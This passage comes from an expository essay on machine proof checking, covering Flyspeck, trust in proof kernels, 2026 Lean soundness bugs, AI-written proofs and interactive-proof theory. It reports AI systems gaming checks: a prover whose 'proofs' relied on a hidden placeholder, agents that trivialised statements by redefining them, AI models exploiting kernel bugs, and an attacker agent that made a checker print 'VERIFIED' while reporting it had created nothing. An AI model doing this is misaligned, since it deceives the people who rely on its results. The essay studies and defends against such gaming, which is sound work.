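| Mathematical text | about 300 pages in ordinary form | about 5 hours | HOL Light |
| Nonlinear inequalities | several hundred, split into more than 23,000 | about 5,000 hours | HOL Light |
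| Linear programs | 43,078 | about 15 hours | HOL Light |
| List of possible counterexamples | 18,762 graphs | a few hours | Isabelle |

The inequalities took so long to check because HOL Light proved the result of every arithmetic operation as a theorem instead of using the processor's floating-point arithmetic. An ordinary program first worked out how to divide each problem into manageable pieces, and HOL Light then proved each piece.

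The linear programs show that certain sets of conditions have no solution. Suppose that x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5. Adding the first condition to 1.42 times the second removes y and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 5, which contradicts the third condition. Outside software found the multipliers, such as 1.42, for each problem, and HOL Light only had to do the addition. The multipliers are certificates, like Cole's factors.

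Processors on Microsoft's cloud service checked the inequalities in July and August 2014. A second run at Radboud University that October gave identical results. Hales reports that three groups checked every part of Flyspeck: his own team, the computer scientist Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. *Formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, 2017) records that the journal received the paper in November 2014 and accepted it in December 2016. A referee could now run the complete proof, which the referees of the 1998 version could not do.

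### The join between HOL Light and Isabelle

No single program has checked the whole Flyspeck proof. The main HOL Light theorem states that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of graphs is complete.

HOL Light proved the inequalities in many separate sessions. It normally cannot pass a theorem from one session to another without repeating the proof, so the team made a version that accepts a theorem from another session if a digital fingerprint of the theorem, including all its definitions and axioms, matches.

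Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow had proved in Isabelle that the list of graphs was complete. Hales translated their statement into HOL Light by hand, and HOL Light took it as an assumption without checking the Isabelle proof. Anyone who accepts the final result must therefore trust Isabelle's kernel. They must also trust the translator and the ML software, because Isabelle had translated the enumeration into the programming language ML and run it there. The hand translation also has to be faithful, and both systems have to use the same list of graphs.

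Hales and colleagues call the hand translation their "single greatest vulnerability to error", but point out that it required no mathematical reasoning and that the two logics are closely related. In his retrospective, Hales calls it the weakest link in the project. The risk is small, but neither kernel would detect the error if the HOL Light version claimed slightly more than Bauer and Nipkow had proved.

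Other members of the project have tried to remove this join between Isabelle and HOL Light. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk automatically translated the Isabelle definitions into OCaml, and John Harrison turned the result into HOL Light definitions. Alexey Solovyev's experiments suggested that HOL Light could then check the list in about 3,000 hours. The work was unfinished when Hales wrote his retrospective, and somebody still had to confirm that Harrison's translation agreed with Hales's.

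### What the work found in the original proof

The team corrected hundreds of small errors while formalising the proof. The most serious problem, which Hales's team had found while preparing the detailed text, was the unjustified assumption about the shapes of regions. They also found a bug in the Java program that listed the graphs. The faulty code never ran in the original proof, but the bug left two graphs out of an early draft of the new proof.

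Flyspeck supports the Kepler conjecture itself, but leaves open whether Hales's 1998 proof has other mistakes, because the proof it checked was a revised one. Hales calls himself a "revisionist", who rebuilds a proof when formalising it, rather than a "scribe", who formalises it as he finds it. His revised text had grown to nearly 600 pages when Christian Marchal introduced a simpler way of dividing up space in 2007. Hales adopted Marchal's method, and the formal proof also uses an entirely new set of inequalities.

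Hales also criticizes some of the project's choices. The Isabelle work defined a planar graph as anything his old graph-drawing algorithm could produce. He then had to prove in HOL Light that this definition agreed with the one used in the rest of the project, which he describes as very unpleasant. He concludes that people should never try to verify code that was not written with verification in mind.

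### What readers still have to trust

The first things to check are the statement being proved and the definitions it uses. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) say in *The Equational Theories Project* that only human review can catch mistakes in them. Proving simple facts about the definitions can help. For example, the Flyspeck team proved that squaring their square root of a non-negative number gives the number back. A wrong definition would probably have failed this test.

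The axioms matter because a user can add to them in a proof assistant, and if an added axiom contradicts the others, every statement becomes provable. Mark Adams, who audited Flyspeck, looked for unapproved axioms and reran the proof. He also considered whether anyone had tampered with the way the system displays statements, since the screen might then show a different theorem from the one the system had proved. His rule was that an auditor "must assume malicious intent" rather than argue that an innocent error would be unlikely.

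The kernel can also have a *soundness bug*, which lets it accept a proof of a false statement. A user can then derive any other statement from the false one. Users may also be able to bypass the kernel. Lean lets programs add a result to its store of accepted theorems without checking it, mainly for speed. The Equational Theories Project therefore replayed its results through the kernel from scratch, restricted the permitted axioms and banned a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler.

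That project also shows how people can report more than a kernel has checked. It settled roughly 22 million questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. Lean checked about 600,000 of the answers, and ordinary programs derived the rest by simple rules, such as "if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". The rules are sound, but a reader who accepts all 22 million answers is also trusting those programs.

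The kernel needs a compiler or similar software to run it, an operating system and a processor. Gonthier argues that these are less worrying than software written for a single proof, because people test them constantly on other work.

### Checking the checkers

Lean's history shows why a small kernel is not enough by itself. Mario Carneiro of Chalmers University recalls in *Lean4Lean* (2024) that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel throughout its release history. Lean 4 added features to make the kernel faster, and these introduced some soundness bugs. The independent checkers for Lean 3 also did not work with Lean 4.

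Carneiro wrote a new checker, Lean4Lean, in Lean itself. It checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the original kernel. Lean4Lean is only partly independent of that kernel, because it follows the original code closely and shares one of its main data structures. Most of the bugs and oddities that Carneiro found in one kernel were also in the other.

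Carneiro's larger aim is to prove that the checker follows Lean's rules. Because the checker closely matches the original kernel, such a proof would also be good evidence that the kernel follows them. He has completed only the first steps. Along the way he found an error in his own earlier proof that every expression in Lean has essentially one type. He now calls that result a conjecture, but he needs some version of it to prove the checker correct.

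Other systems have similar projects. Candle is a verified implementation of HOL Light. MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a checker for Coq written and verified in Coq. When Carneiro wrote, MetaRocq could not yet handle Coq's standard library, and it assumed the correctness of one component that had caused soundness bugs.

Even a finished project of this kind would show only that a program follows the rules of its logic, not that those rules are free of contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent logic of this strength can prove its own consistency. Such a proof would give little assurance anyway, because a contradictory logic can prove everything, including that it is consistent.

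People can prove one logic consistent by assuming that another is. Carneiro showed that the logic of Lean 3 is consistent if standard set theory, extended with axioms for certain very large infinite sets, is consistent. Mathematicians have studied those axioms for decades without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that they are consistent, but not a proof.

### Has the trust only moved?

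People who once trusted referees now have to trust a kernel, a compiler and some axioms, but these are much easier to examine. The kernel of HOL Light is a few hundred lines long, and everyone who uses HOL Light has a reason to care whether it is right, whereas few people had any reason to read the code for the original Kepler proof.

People also reuse the same kernel for thousands of proofs, so each inspection or repair benefits all of them. They read, discuss and build on kernels and libraries, which partly answers the complaint by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that nobody would discuss a machine's proof. But years of ordinary use are weaker evidence of soundness than they seem. Carneiro points out that soundness bugs tend to lie in cases the developers never thought of, and honest users may never reach them. A bug in a shared kernel could also affect every proof that relies on that kernel.

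The best answer to the objection is that anyone can attack a kernel, and a successful attack is easy to confirm. The attacker only has to get the kernel to accept a proof of a false statement, and everyone else can run that proof. By contrast, the two groups of topologists who exchanged contradictory proofs could not find the mistake in either. An open kernel also lets strangers work together. More than fifty people, many of them strangers to each other, contributed to the Equational Theories Project, and the organisers did not have to judge each contributor's reliability before accepting a proof.

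The specification has fewer of these advantages, because each new theorem needs its own statement and often its own definitions. For the four colour theorem, these came to about 230 lines, which a careful reader can check in full. Readers would struggle to check tens of thousands of lines in full, much as the referees did with the Kepler proof.

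## How proof checkers have coped with proofs written by AI

Until 2026, most users of proof assistants were honest. That year AI systems submitted more formal proofs than people could read, and some of the people and systems producing them looked for ways to cheat. Most of this work used Lean. Faults in Lean's kernel caused it to accept several false theorems, and its developers fixed the best-known one within an hour of hearing about it. A more common problem was a valid proof of the wrong statement.

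### What the AI systems produced

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. By its account, an internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalised the main results in Lean.

In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined their own review project's 18 reports on the ten chapters. No confirmed error in a main result remained, but the reports vary in depth, and three chapters had only one report each.

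Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, is the least settled. One reviewer wanted minor revisions, while another thought several steps were too compressed for anyone to check independently. Neither found an error. Lean had accepted a formal version of the proof, so the theorem is very probably true if the formal statement matches the chapter's claim, even though a specialist could not fully check the written proof.

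In an early report on chapter 6, a reviewer mistakenly objected to a formula after reading it in text that a program had extracted from the PDF. The program had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the project withdrew it after someone looked at the original page.

Other mathematicians have also begun to use the results. OpenAI had shown that a lattice problem is hard to solve even approximately, within a factor of *n*^(1/400). Song then showed that it is hard even within the much looser factor of *n*^(1/8 − ε). If Song's proof is right and uses the same definitions, it implies OpenAI's result. Sienicki and Sienicki consider Song's proof the strongest outside support for any of the ten results. In two other papers, mathematicians used the method of chapter 3 to construct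 new examples, which is good evidence that they understood it.

Anthropic reported a result about the Riemann hypothesis the same month. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, and mathematicians had proved this for about 42 per cent of them. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, a Claude model raised this to more than 66 per cent, the proof was formalised in Lean, and an independent proof by a different method later gave the same bounds.

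OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, announced in September, has less support so far. Writing and checking the Lean version took 17 hours. Human reviewers had not finished reviewing the 166-page report by late September, and the first two papers to build on it assumed it was correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, said on 11 September that it "has apparently been settled", but that the institute would deliberately take its time evaluating the proof. The proof does not settle the versions of the problem without an outside force, which are the ones most people have in mind.

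On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, claiming to have fully or partly solved 372 open problems. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that Lean had checked 162 of the manuscripts, leaving 560 unchecked by Lean. It also reports that OpenAI soon withdrew or revised several manuscripts because of errors. It does not say which of the errors were in Lean-checked manuscripts, and only errors in those manuscripts would count against Lean or the formal statements.

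The year's longest formal proof came from a university group. In *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem*, Chow, Liao and Qin (2026) describe a project with 1,945,081 lines of Lean, about four times as many as Flyspeck. It proves a 1982 theorem about which three-dimensional spaces can have positive curvature of a certain kind, using only Lean's three standard axioms. Chow, Liao and Qin expect AI systems to write far more formal proofs than people can review line by line, and they think people should concentrate on the definitions and statements and leave the rest to the kernel.

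### False theorems that Lean accepted

That plan depends on the kernel, in which people and AI systems found a series of faults in July and August 2026. Lean's developers described the repairs in the Lean Language Reference's release notes *Lean 4.32.1*, *Lean 4.32.2*, *Lean 4.33.0* and *Lean 4.33.1* (all 2026). The table lists the main faults, and its last column concerns nanoda, a separately written checker for Lean proofs.

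| Repaired release | What Lean failed to check | Who found or exploited it | Did nanoda catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Stray variables in one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated |
| 28 July | The types of some arguments that a definition never uses | Ramana Kumar | Yes, but Kumar also exploited a different bug in nanoda |
| 21 August | Whether an expression was well formed, before deciding that it was not a proposition | OpenAI's internal models | No |
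| 21 August | Whether two expressions were equal, regardless of earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with its internal models | Yes |
| 21 August | Whether a counter in the computer's memory had overflowed | Not stated | Yes |

The fault from 28 July became famous because Lean accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Kumar published on 25 July. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved or disproved it.

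Kumar knew it was false. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, he published it as a joke while launching his company, which uses Candle, the verified version of HOL Light that he helped write. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* records that Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after the report, and they released the new version the same day. The release notes do not record when OpenAI reported its faults, so readers cannot compare the repair times from the notes alone.

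The release of 10 August fixed three more soundness bugs. The release of 21 August had to fix one bug twice because the first repair missed a second copy of the faulty code in the kernel.

Nanoda rejected both of the false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from the fault in comparing expressions, but it accepted the false proof based on the fault about propositions, because it had the same fault as Lean's kernel. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker, does not have this fault, even though Carneiro based it closely on the original kernel. A checker's history is therefore only a rough guide to which errors it will share with the kernel.

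The Collatz file shows why using two checkers protects less against deliberate cheating than against honest mistakes. An honest mistake would seldom get past both checkers if their errors were unrelated. But an adversary can look for a bug in each checker and write a single proof that exploits both, as Kumar did. The nanoda bug he used had been independently reported and fixed shortly before, so people with the newest version were safe.

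OpenAI's ten formal proofs from August used Lean 4.32.0, and the proof of Hamilton's theorem used Lean 4.29.0, both released before these repairs. There is no evidence that either project relies on a bug, and rechecking the stored proofs with a repaired kernel would rule out the known bugs.

Some faults outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's blue ticks beside it. A bug in how Lean cuts up text caused this, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The security company found the bug while testing GPT-5.6 on code review, and stresses that the kernel was not at fault.

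Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more of this. In a comment that Openwall (2026) reproduces, he wrote that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." The organisation that develops Lean has promised more testing and more independent checkers. A public site, Lean Kernel Arena, already tests checkers. Its *sonanoda* page reports that this experimental variant of the nanoda checker rejected all 49 bad proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 good ones. Such tests protect against bugs that somebody has already thought of, so they help less against a system that is good at finding new ones.

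Human readers and Claude could both tell that the Collatz "disproof" was a cheat. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* offers a bet, which someone has taken, that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that does not express what its author meant. No improvement to the kernel will catch one, because the proof of that statement can be valid.

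Some of Lean's conventions make it easy to misstate a claim by accident. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it replaces any negative answer with zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The harmless-looking claim that *n* − 1 is less than *n* for every natural number *n* is therefore false in Lean, because 0 − 1 = 0. Lean also sets 2/0 to 0.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) searched for such problems in five sets of Lean exercises used to compare AI systems. It examined about 10,000 exercises, counting the different versions in circulation. Its programs raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases (399 by a count elsewhere in the paper), there was a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Many of the versions are copies of each other and a warning may be a false alarm, so these numbers are not error rates.

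One exercise was wrong before anyone translated it. It gave the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* by the formula

*x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)^*n*, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*.

The values *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 solve the equation and give *u* = 1. The formula's left side is then √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula swaps *x* and *u*. The Lean version also mistakenly omitted the condition that *u* = *y* − 2*x*.

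A statement can also be too easy to prove. In one exercise, the conditions required that no number smaller than *N* be a period of a certain pattern, but under the formal definition, Lean could easily prove that a smaller number was a period. The conditions therefore contradicted each other, so any conclusion followed from them. An AI system could earn full marks without doing the intended mathematics.

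Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such defects can raise or lower a system's score. A false statement lowers the score because no system can validly prove it.

At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system that writes proofs for the proof checker Lean, relied on a hidden `sorry`, the placeholder Lean users write where a proof is missing. Lean normally warns users about `sorry`, but a bug in versions before 4.20.0 suppressed the warning in some cases, so the evaluation counted the unfinished proofs as complete. The system had been trained with rewards for proofs that passed.

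Long projects have the same trouble on a larger scale. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, had AI agents formalise an important step in a theorem about quantum computing. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines in 63 days. On 29 April, 114 of the 283 statements the project needed were still not fully formalised, although the work looked almost finished because only one `sorry` remained.

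The agents had moved many of the difficulties instead of solving them. Some had added the missing step to a theorem's assumptions. Where the paper proves that two expressions are equal, one agent had defined the first to be the second, so the proof was trivial and Lean accepted it. Elsewhere, the paper needs an object close to a given measurement, but the formal statement allowed an unrelated object in a one-dimensional space.

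None of these proofs contained a logical error. Lu and colleagues restored the intended statements, which raised the number of placeholders from one to ten, and the agents then had to prove what they had skipped. The team also wrote programs to look for suspicious assumptions, one of which flagged 63 statements in the 6 May version of the project. Finally, a mathematician who had co-written the original paper checked the main statements, and the team went through the definitions those statements relied on.

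Formal proofs of software have gaps of this kind too. Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. A post on kirancodes.me describes an attempt to break it. The passage quoted in a Hacker News thread (bumbledraven, 2026) reports two bugs, both outside the part the proofs covered. One bug allowed an input to make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. The proofs had assumed that this software was correct.

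### How to check a proof from someone who may be cheating

Lean's developers now recommend a program called Comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest. In December 2025, Rute (2025) described it as "at best, in beta". By August 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) was relying on it to judge AI systems' attempts at 68 unsolved problems.

Comparator starts with a trusted copy of the statement, written by the people who set the problem. The AI system never has access to this copy. It can change anything on its own machine, including its copy of Lean, but only the text of its proof leaves that machine.

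Comparator then compiles the submission in a sandbox, an environment with very little access to the rest of the computer. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is compiling it, and without a sandbox, such a program might be able to change the verdict.

The next step is to compare the statement the submission proves with the trusted one. The two statements must be identical, and so must every definition they depend on. Otherwise, a system asked to prove something about prime numbers could redefine "prime" to make the proof easier.

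Comparator also checks that the proof uses only the three axioms that ordinary Lean mathematics needs. Lean treats `sorry` as an extra axiom, so this check catches unfinished proofs. Finally, Comparator reruns the whole proof through the kernel, in case the submission bypassed it the first time.

An older program, SafeVerify, does much the same job. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, used it to check proofs by the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 for 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, and it accepted 147. He then repeated the check with Comparator, which was written separately and agreed with SafeVerify on nearly everything. Comparator rejected the answers to five conjectures because their formal statements had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had run out of time or memory to check, which brought the total to 144.

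These programs still depend on the kernel. According to the release notes for 28 July, the Collatz bug worked against Comparator. One of the bugs fixed on 10 August did too. The bug that Hulin found did not work against Comparator, because it needed a malicious program running alongside the kernel, which Comparator prevents. Lean's developers therefore advise people who expect cheating to use an up-to-date nanoda as well.

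Comparator also doesn't check whether the trusted statement matches the original question. In FrontierMath Erdős, an AI pipeline wrote 18 of the statements, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Paul Erdős's problems, reviewed each one. Even an expert may find that the original question has more than one meaning. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. An AI system disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and the question is still open for a third.

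### DeMillo and Lipton's case against machine proofs

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 essay on proofs as a social process, believe these events prove them right. They call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that producing a proof now takes almost no effort but reading one takes as much as ever, so a company that releases 722 manuscripts is asking mathematicians to spend their careers sorting through them. They also make three specific objections, about specification, regress and usefulness.

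DeMillo and Lipton's objection about specification is that a program that checks proofs cannot work out the right definitions. They begin with Leonhard Euler, who believed in 1750 that a solid with flat faces always satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Euler had not thought of such solids, and mathematicians argued for about a century before settling on the right definition. An AI system may misunderstand a definition and produce a flawless proof of a trivial problem, and experts will then spend days finding out which problem it solved.

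The benchmark audits and the experience of Lu and colleagues support this. But DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that provers will "always" report failure on interesting theorems because the definitions never settle. Lu and colleagues did settle theirs, with help from one of the people who knew the subject best. This took a lot of work. People and AI reviewers left 21,651 comments and reports, more than half of them about the mathematics or its agreement with the paper. Few of the 162 Lean-checked papers from October are likely to get that much attention.

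The objection about regress is that the checker itself needs checking. DeMillo and Lipton point to all the software in Lean's trusted base, and cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, which showed that reading a program's code is not enough to trust it, because the tools that compile it may be corrupt. They add that as more results depend on the same library, one hidden contradiction in it could undermine all of them, which they call a "Single Point of Collapse".

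Their evidence is partly wrong. They write that nanoda failed on the Collatz proof because it shared a blind spot with Lean's kernel. According to the release notes for 28 July, nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, and Kumar used a separate one. Their explanation does fit the August fault about propositions, which they do not mention. They also include the AI model's reasoning among the things a reader must trust. This is wrong for the proof, since the kernel checks each step no matter how the model found it, but it is a fair point about the statement if the model wrote that too.

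They are right to object to the claim of "absolute correctness" on Lean's home page, which Lean's release notes contradict. But a fault in a kernel does less lasting damage than they suggest. Once the developers have fixed it, anyone can recheck the old proofs, and those that relied on the fault will fail. The danger is greatest for someone who has to act before the fault is found, for example by deploying a program.

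Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, is calm about soundness bugs. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written after the Collatz affair, he notes that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and that somebody may find a terrible one tomorrow. In an earlier mailing-list discussion with Matthias Schmalz and others, he said he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoiled by unrealistic models, wrong axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

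Most of the evidence from 2026 supports Paulson's view. The kernel bugs in the release notes were found by people and AI systems looking for bugs, while the wrong statements turned up in ordinary research. But Paulson's experience was with human users, who had little reason to attack the kernel. An AI system rewarded for accepted proofs does have a reason, so his experience may be a poor guide to what such systems will do.

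The last objection is that even a correct proof may be useless. DeMillo and Lipton value proofs because people learn from them and borrow their ideas. A machine proof that nobody can read shows only that the theorem is true. They suggest that AI companies pick one interesting theorem and send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to answer the audience's questions about it.

They treat Terence Tao, one of the best-known mathematicians to use Lean, as a partial ally. By their account, he called 2026 the "summer of Lean soundness bugs" and worries that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for better ones. He also thinks mathematicians have overvalued solving problems and undervalued explaining them. As they describe him, Tao considers an unexplained machine proof unfinished, whereas DeMillo and Lipton deny that it is a proof at all.

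Their objection is strongest for papers that nobody reads, but it does not fit all machine proofs. The formalisation by Lu and colleagues corrected several errors in the published proof and improved its main estimate, and Thomas Vidick then used their library to complete a formal proof of the whole theorem. Mathematicians have also built on several of OpenAI's August results, sometimes with AI's help. The objection matters less in engineering, too. Someone who uses a compression program wants to know that it will not corrupt a file, and doesn't need to learn anything from the proof.

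## What a weaker checker can verify in theory

Lean's kernel can check AI systems' proofs of interesting theorems that it could never discover itself. Computer scientists have studied this arrangement since the 1980s. They call the two parties the *prover*, which may be extremely capable and dishonest, and the *verifier*, which has limited abilities but follows its instructions. They want to know which true claims the prover can get the verifier to accept without also being able to make it accept false ones.

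### A proof of 200 terabytes

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

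The first half of this result is easy to check, because a computer can test a given colouring in a second. Nobody knows a comparably short certificate for the second half. Heule and colleagues wrote the problem as a logical formula with one variable for each number, true for red and false for blue. Each triple adds two conditions, called clauses, which require at least one of its numbers to be red and at least one to be blue. A *SAT solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying every clause, had to show that none exist. The team split the problem into a million cases, and the computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

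The last step is simple. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Since

5180² + 5865² = 625² + 7800² = 7825²,

neither colour is left for 7,825. The hard part is showing that *every* valid colouring is like this. The solvers' record of that reasoning fills almost 200 terabytes. The team published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000.

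Each step in such a proof adds a clause that follows from earlier ones. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a tiny example with four clauses:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The proof first adds clause 5, "*x*", with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes *x* is false. Clause 1 then requires *y* to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false, so *x* must be true. The next step has the hint "5, 3, 4". With *x* true, clause 3 requires *y* to be true and clause 4 requires it to be false, so no values satisfy all four clauses. The hints save the checker from searching, and a wrong hint only makes a step fail.

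The 2016 proof had no hints, so its checker, drat-trim, had to search. Nobody had proved drat-trim correct. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) designed a format with hints and a checker that fits in 25 lines of Python. They also wrote a version in Coq and proved that it accepts only formulas that are impossible to satisfy, whatever data it receives, so readers no longer had to trust drat-trim, a modified version of which supplied the hints.

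Adding hints increased the proof to 389 terabytes. The verified checker needed 67 megabytes of memory but took 2,608 processor-days, about five times as long as the solvers had taken to regenerate the proof. Checking this proof requires no ingenuity, but unlike checking Cole's factors, it takes a great deal of time.

The checker's result applies to the formula, so someone still had to confirm that the formula expressed the problem about triples. People could do this by reading the 19-line program that generated it. The same three researchers later removed the need to rely on that reading in *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (2019), by stating the original problem in Coq and proving that its solutions correspond to the formula's.

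### Checkers written by AI agents

Security engineers rely on solver answers such as "no attack path exists", which nobody can confirm by looking at them. Philipp had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, build verified checkers for several kinds of solver. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a human reviewed only the specifications. For most certificate formats, the agents wrote one checker in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers used in verifying 20 pieces of software. These were 17 of the project's own examples and the three Rust checkers, so the figure is a poor guide to how well the method would work on other people's code.

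Philipp then tested the system with deliberate defects. The checker rejected all five false certificates, but the tools around the checkers had six gaps. An AI agent playing the attacker had altered the code that prints the verdict, so that a checker printed "VERIFIED" after rejecting a proof under a certain setting. The agent reported that it had created nothing. The checker's correctness proof still passed because it did not cover the printing code.

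The project also found faults in older, unverified checkers, including drat-trim. Drat-trim treats a number with a leading zero as octal (base eight), so it reads 010 as 8. Given a file that makes variable 8 true and variable 010 false, it wrongly reports a contradiction. Nothing suggests that this affected the proof about triples, which Cruz-Filipe and colleagues' checker has also confirmed.

### Freivalds's random test

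A verifier can save time by asking a few random questions and accepting a small, known chance of error. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a well-known example in 1979. Suppose a prover claims to have multiplied two matrices (tables of numbers):

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], claimed product C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, describes a test of whether AB = C that picks a random vector *r* and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, which require much less computation than multiplying two matrices.

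| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

The vector (1, 0) tests only the first column, which is correct. Of the four vectors made of zeros and ones, (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error. Whatever the size of the matrices, at least half of such vectors expose a false product. If an entry in column *j* is wrong, switching the *j*th number in *r* from 0 to 1 changes the difference between A(B*r*) and C*r* in that entry's row, so the two versions of *r* cannot both pass. Twenty random vectors therefore miss a false product less than once in a million times, and a correct product always passes.

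For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, while each test takes about 300 million. But the test is reliable only if the prover commits to its answer before it can predict the vector. With a two-column answer, a prover that knew the verifier would use (1, 0) could put anything in the second column without being caught. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) describes removing the randomness, while still checking faster than multiplying, as a longstanding challenge. The paper makes progress on cases where few entries are wrong.

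### Questioning the prover

In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks a series of questions, each depending on earlier answers. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced one of the most useful interactive proofs, the *sum-check protocol*, in 1990. It checks the sum of a polynomial over all ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1.

The polynomial *g*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + 2*x* + 1 takes the values 1, 1, 3 and 4 when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. These add up to 9, but the prover claims 10. The prover and the checker both work modulo 101, keeping only remainders on division by 101, which does not affect the small numbers below.

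1. The verifier asks for the sum over *y* alone, as a polynomial in *x*. The true answer is 5*x* + 2, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 6*x* + 2, whose values add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 4. The prover's polynomial gives 26, so the prover must now defend the claim that *g*(4, 0) + *g*(4, 1) = 26. The true sum is 22.
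3. The verifier asks for *g*(4, *y*). The true answer is 4*y* + 9, but the prover sends 4*y* + 11, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 26.
4. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 39. The verifier works out that *g*(4, 7) = 37 and rejects the claim.

Each false claim forces the prover to make another, until the verifier can check one directly. The prover escapes detection only if the verifier picks a random number at which a false polynomial and the true one agree. In the first round, the two agree only at *x* = 0. In general, two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points.

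With 100 variables, the sum has 2^100 terms, but the verifier asks only 100 questions and evaluates *g* once. If each variable appears to at most the third power and the arithmetic is modulo a prime near 2^61, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability less than one in a quadrillion, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

The protocol also works for logic. Replacing "not *x*" with 1 − *x* and "*x* and *y*" with *xy* turns a formula into a polynomial that equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so the sum counts the solutions. After Heule and colleagues simplified it, the formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables, so in principle a prover could show in about that many rounds that it has no solutions. But the prover's standard method adds up 2^3745 terms, which no computer can do.

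Adi Shamir soon extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a verifier can confirm a "yes" through an interactive proof, using randomness and a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with polynomially growing memory, however long it takes. One example is which player can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, on a board of any size. A verifier could be almost certain of the winner without being able to find the winning moves.

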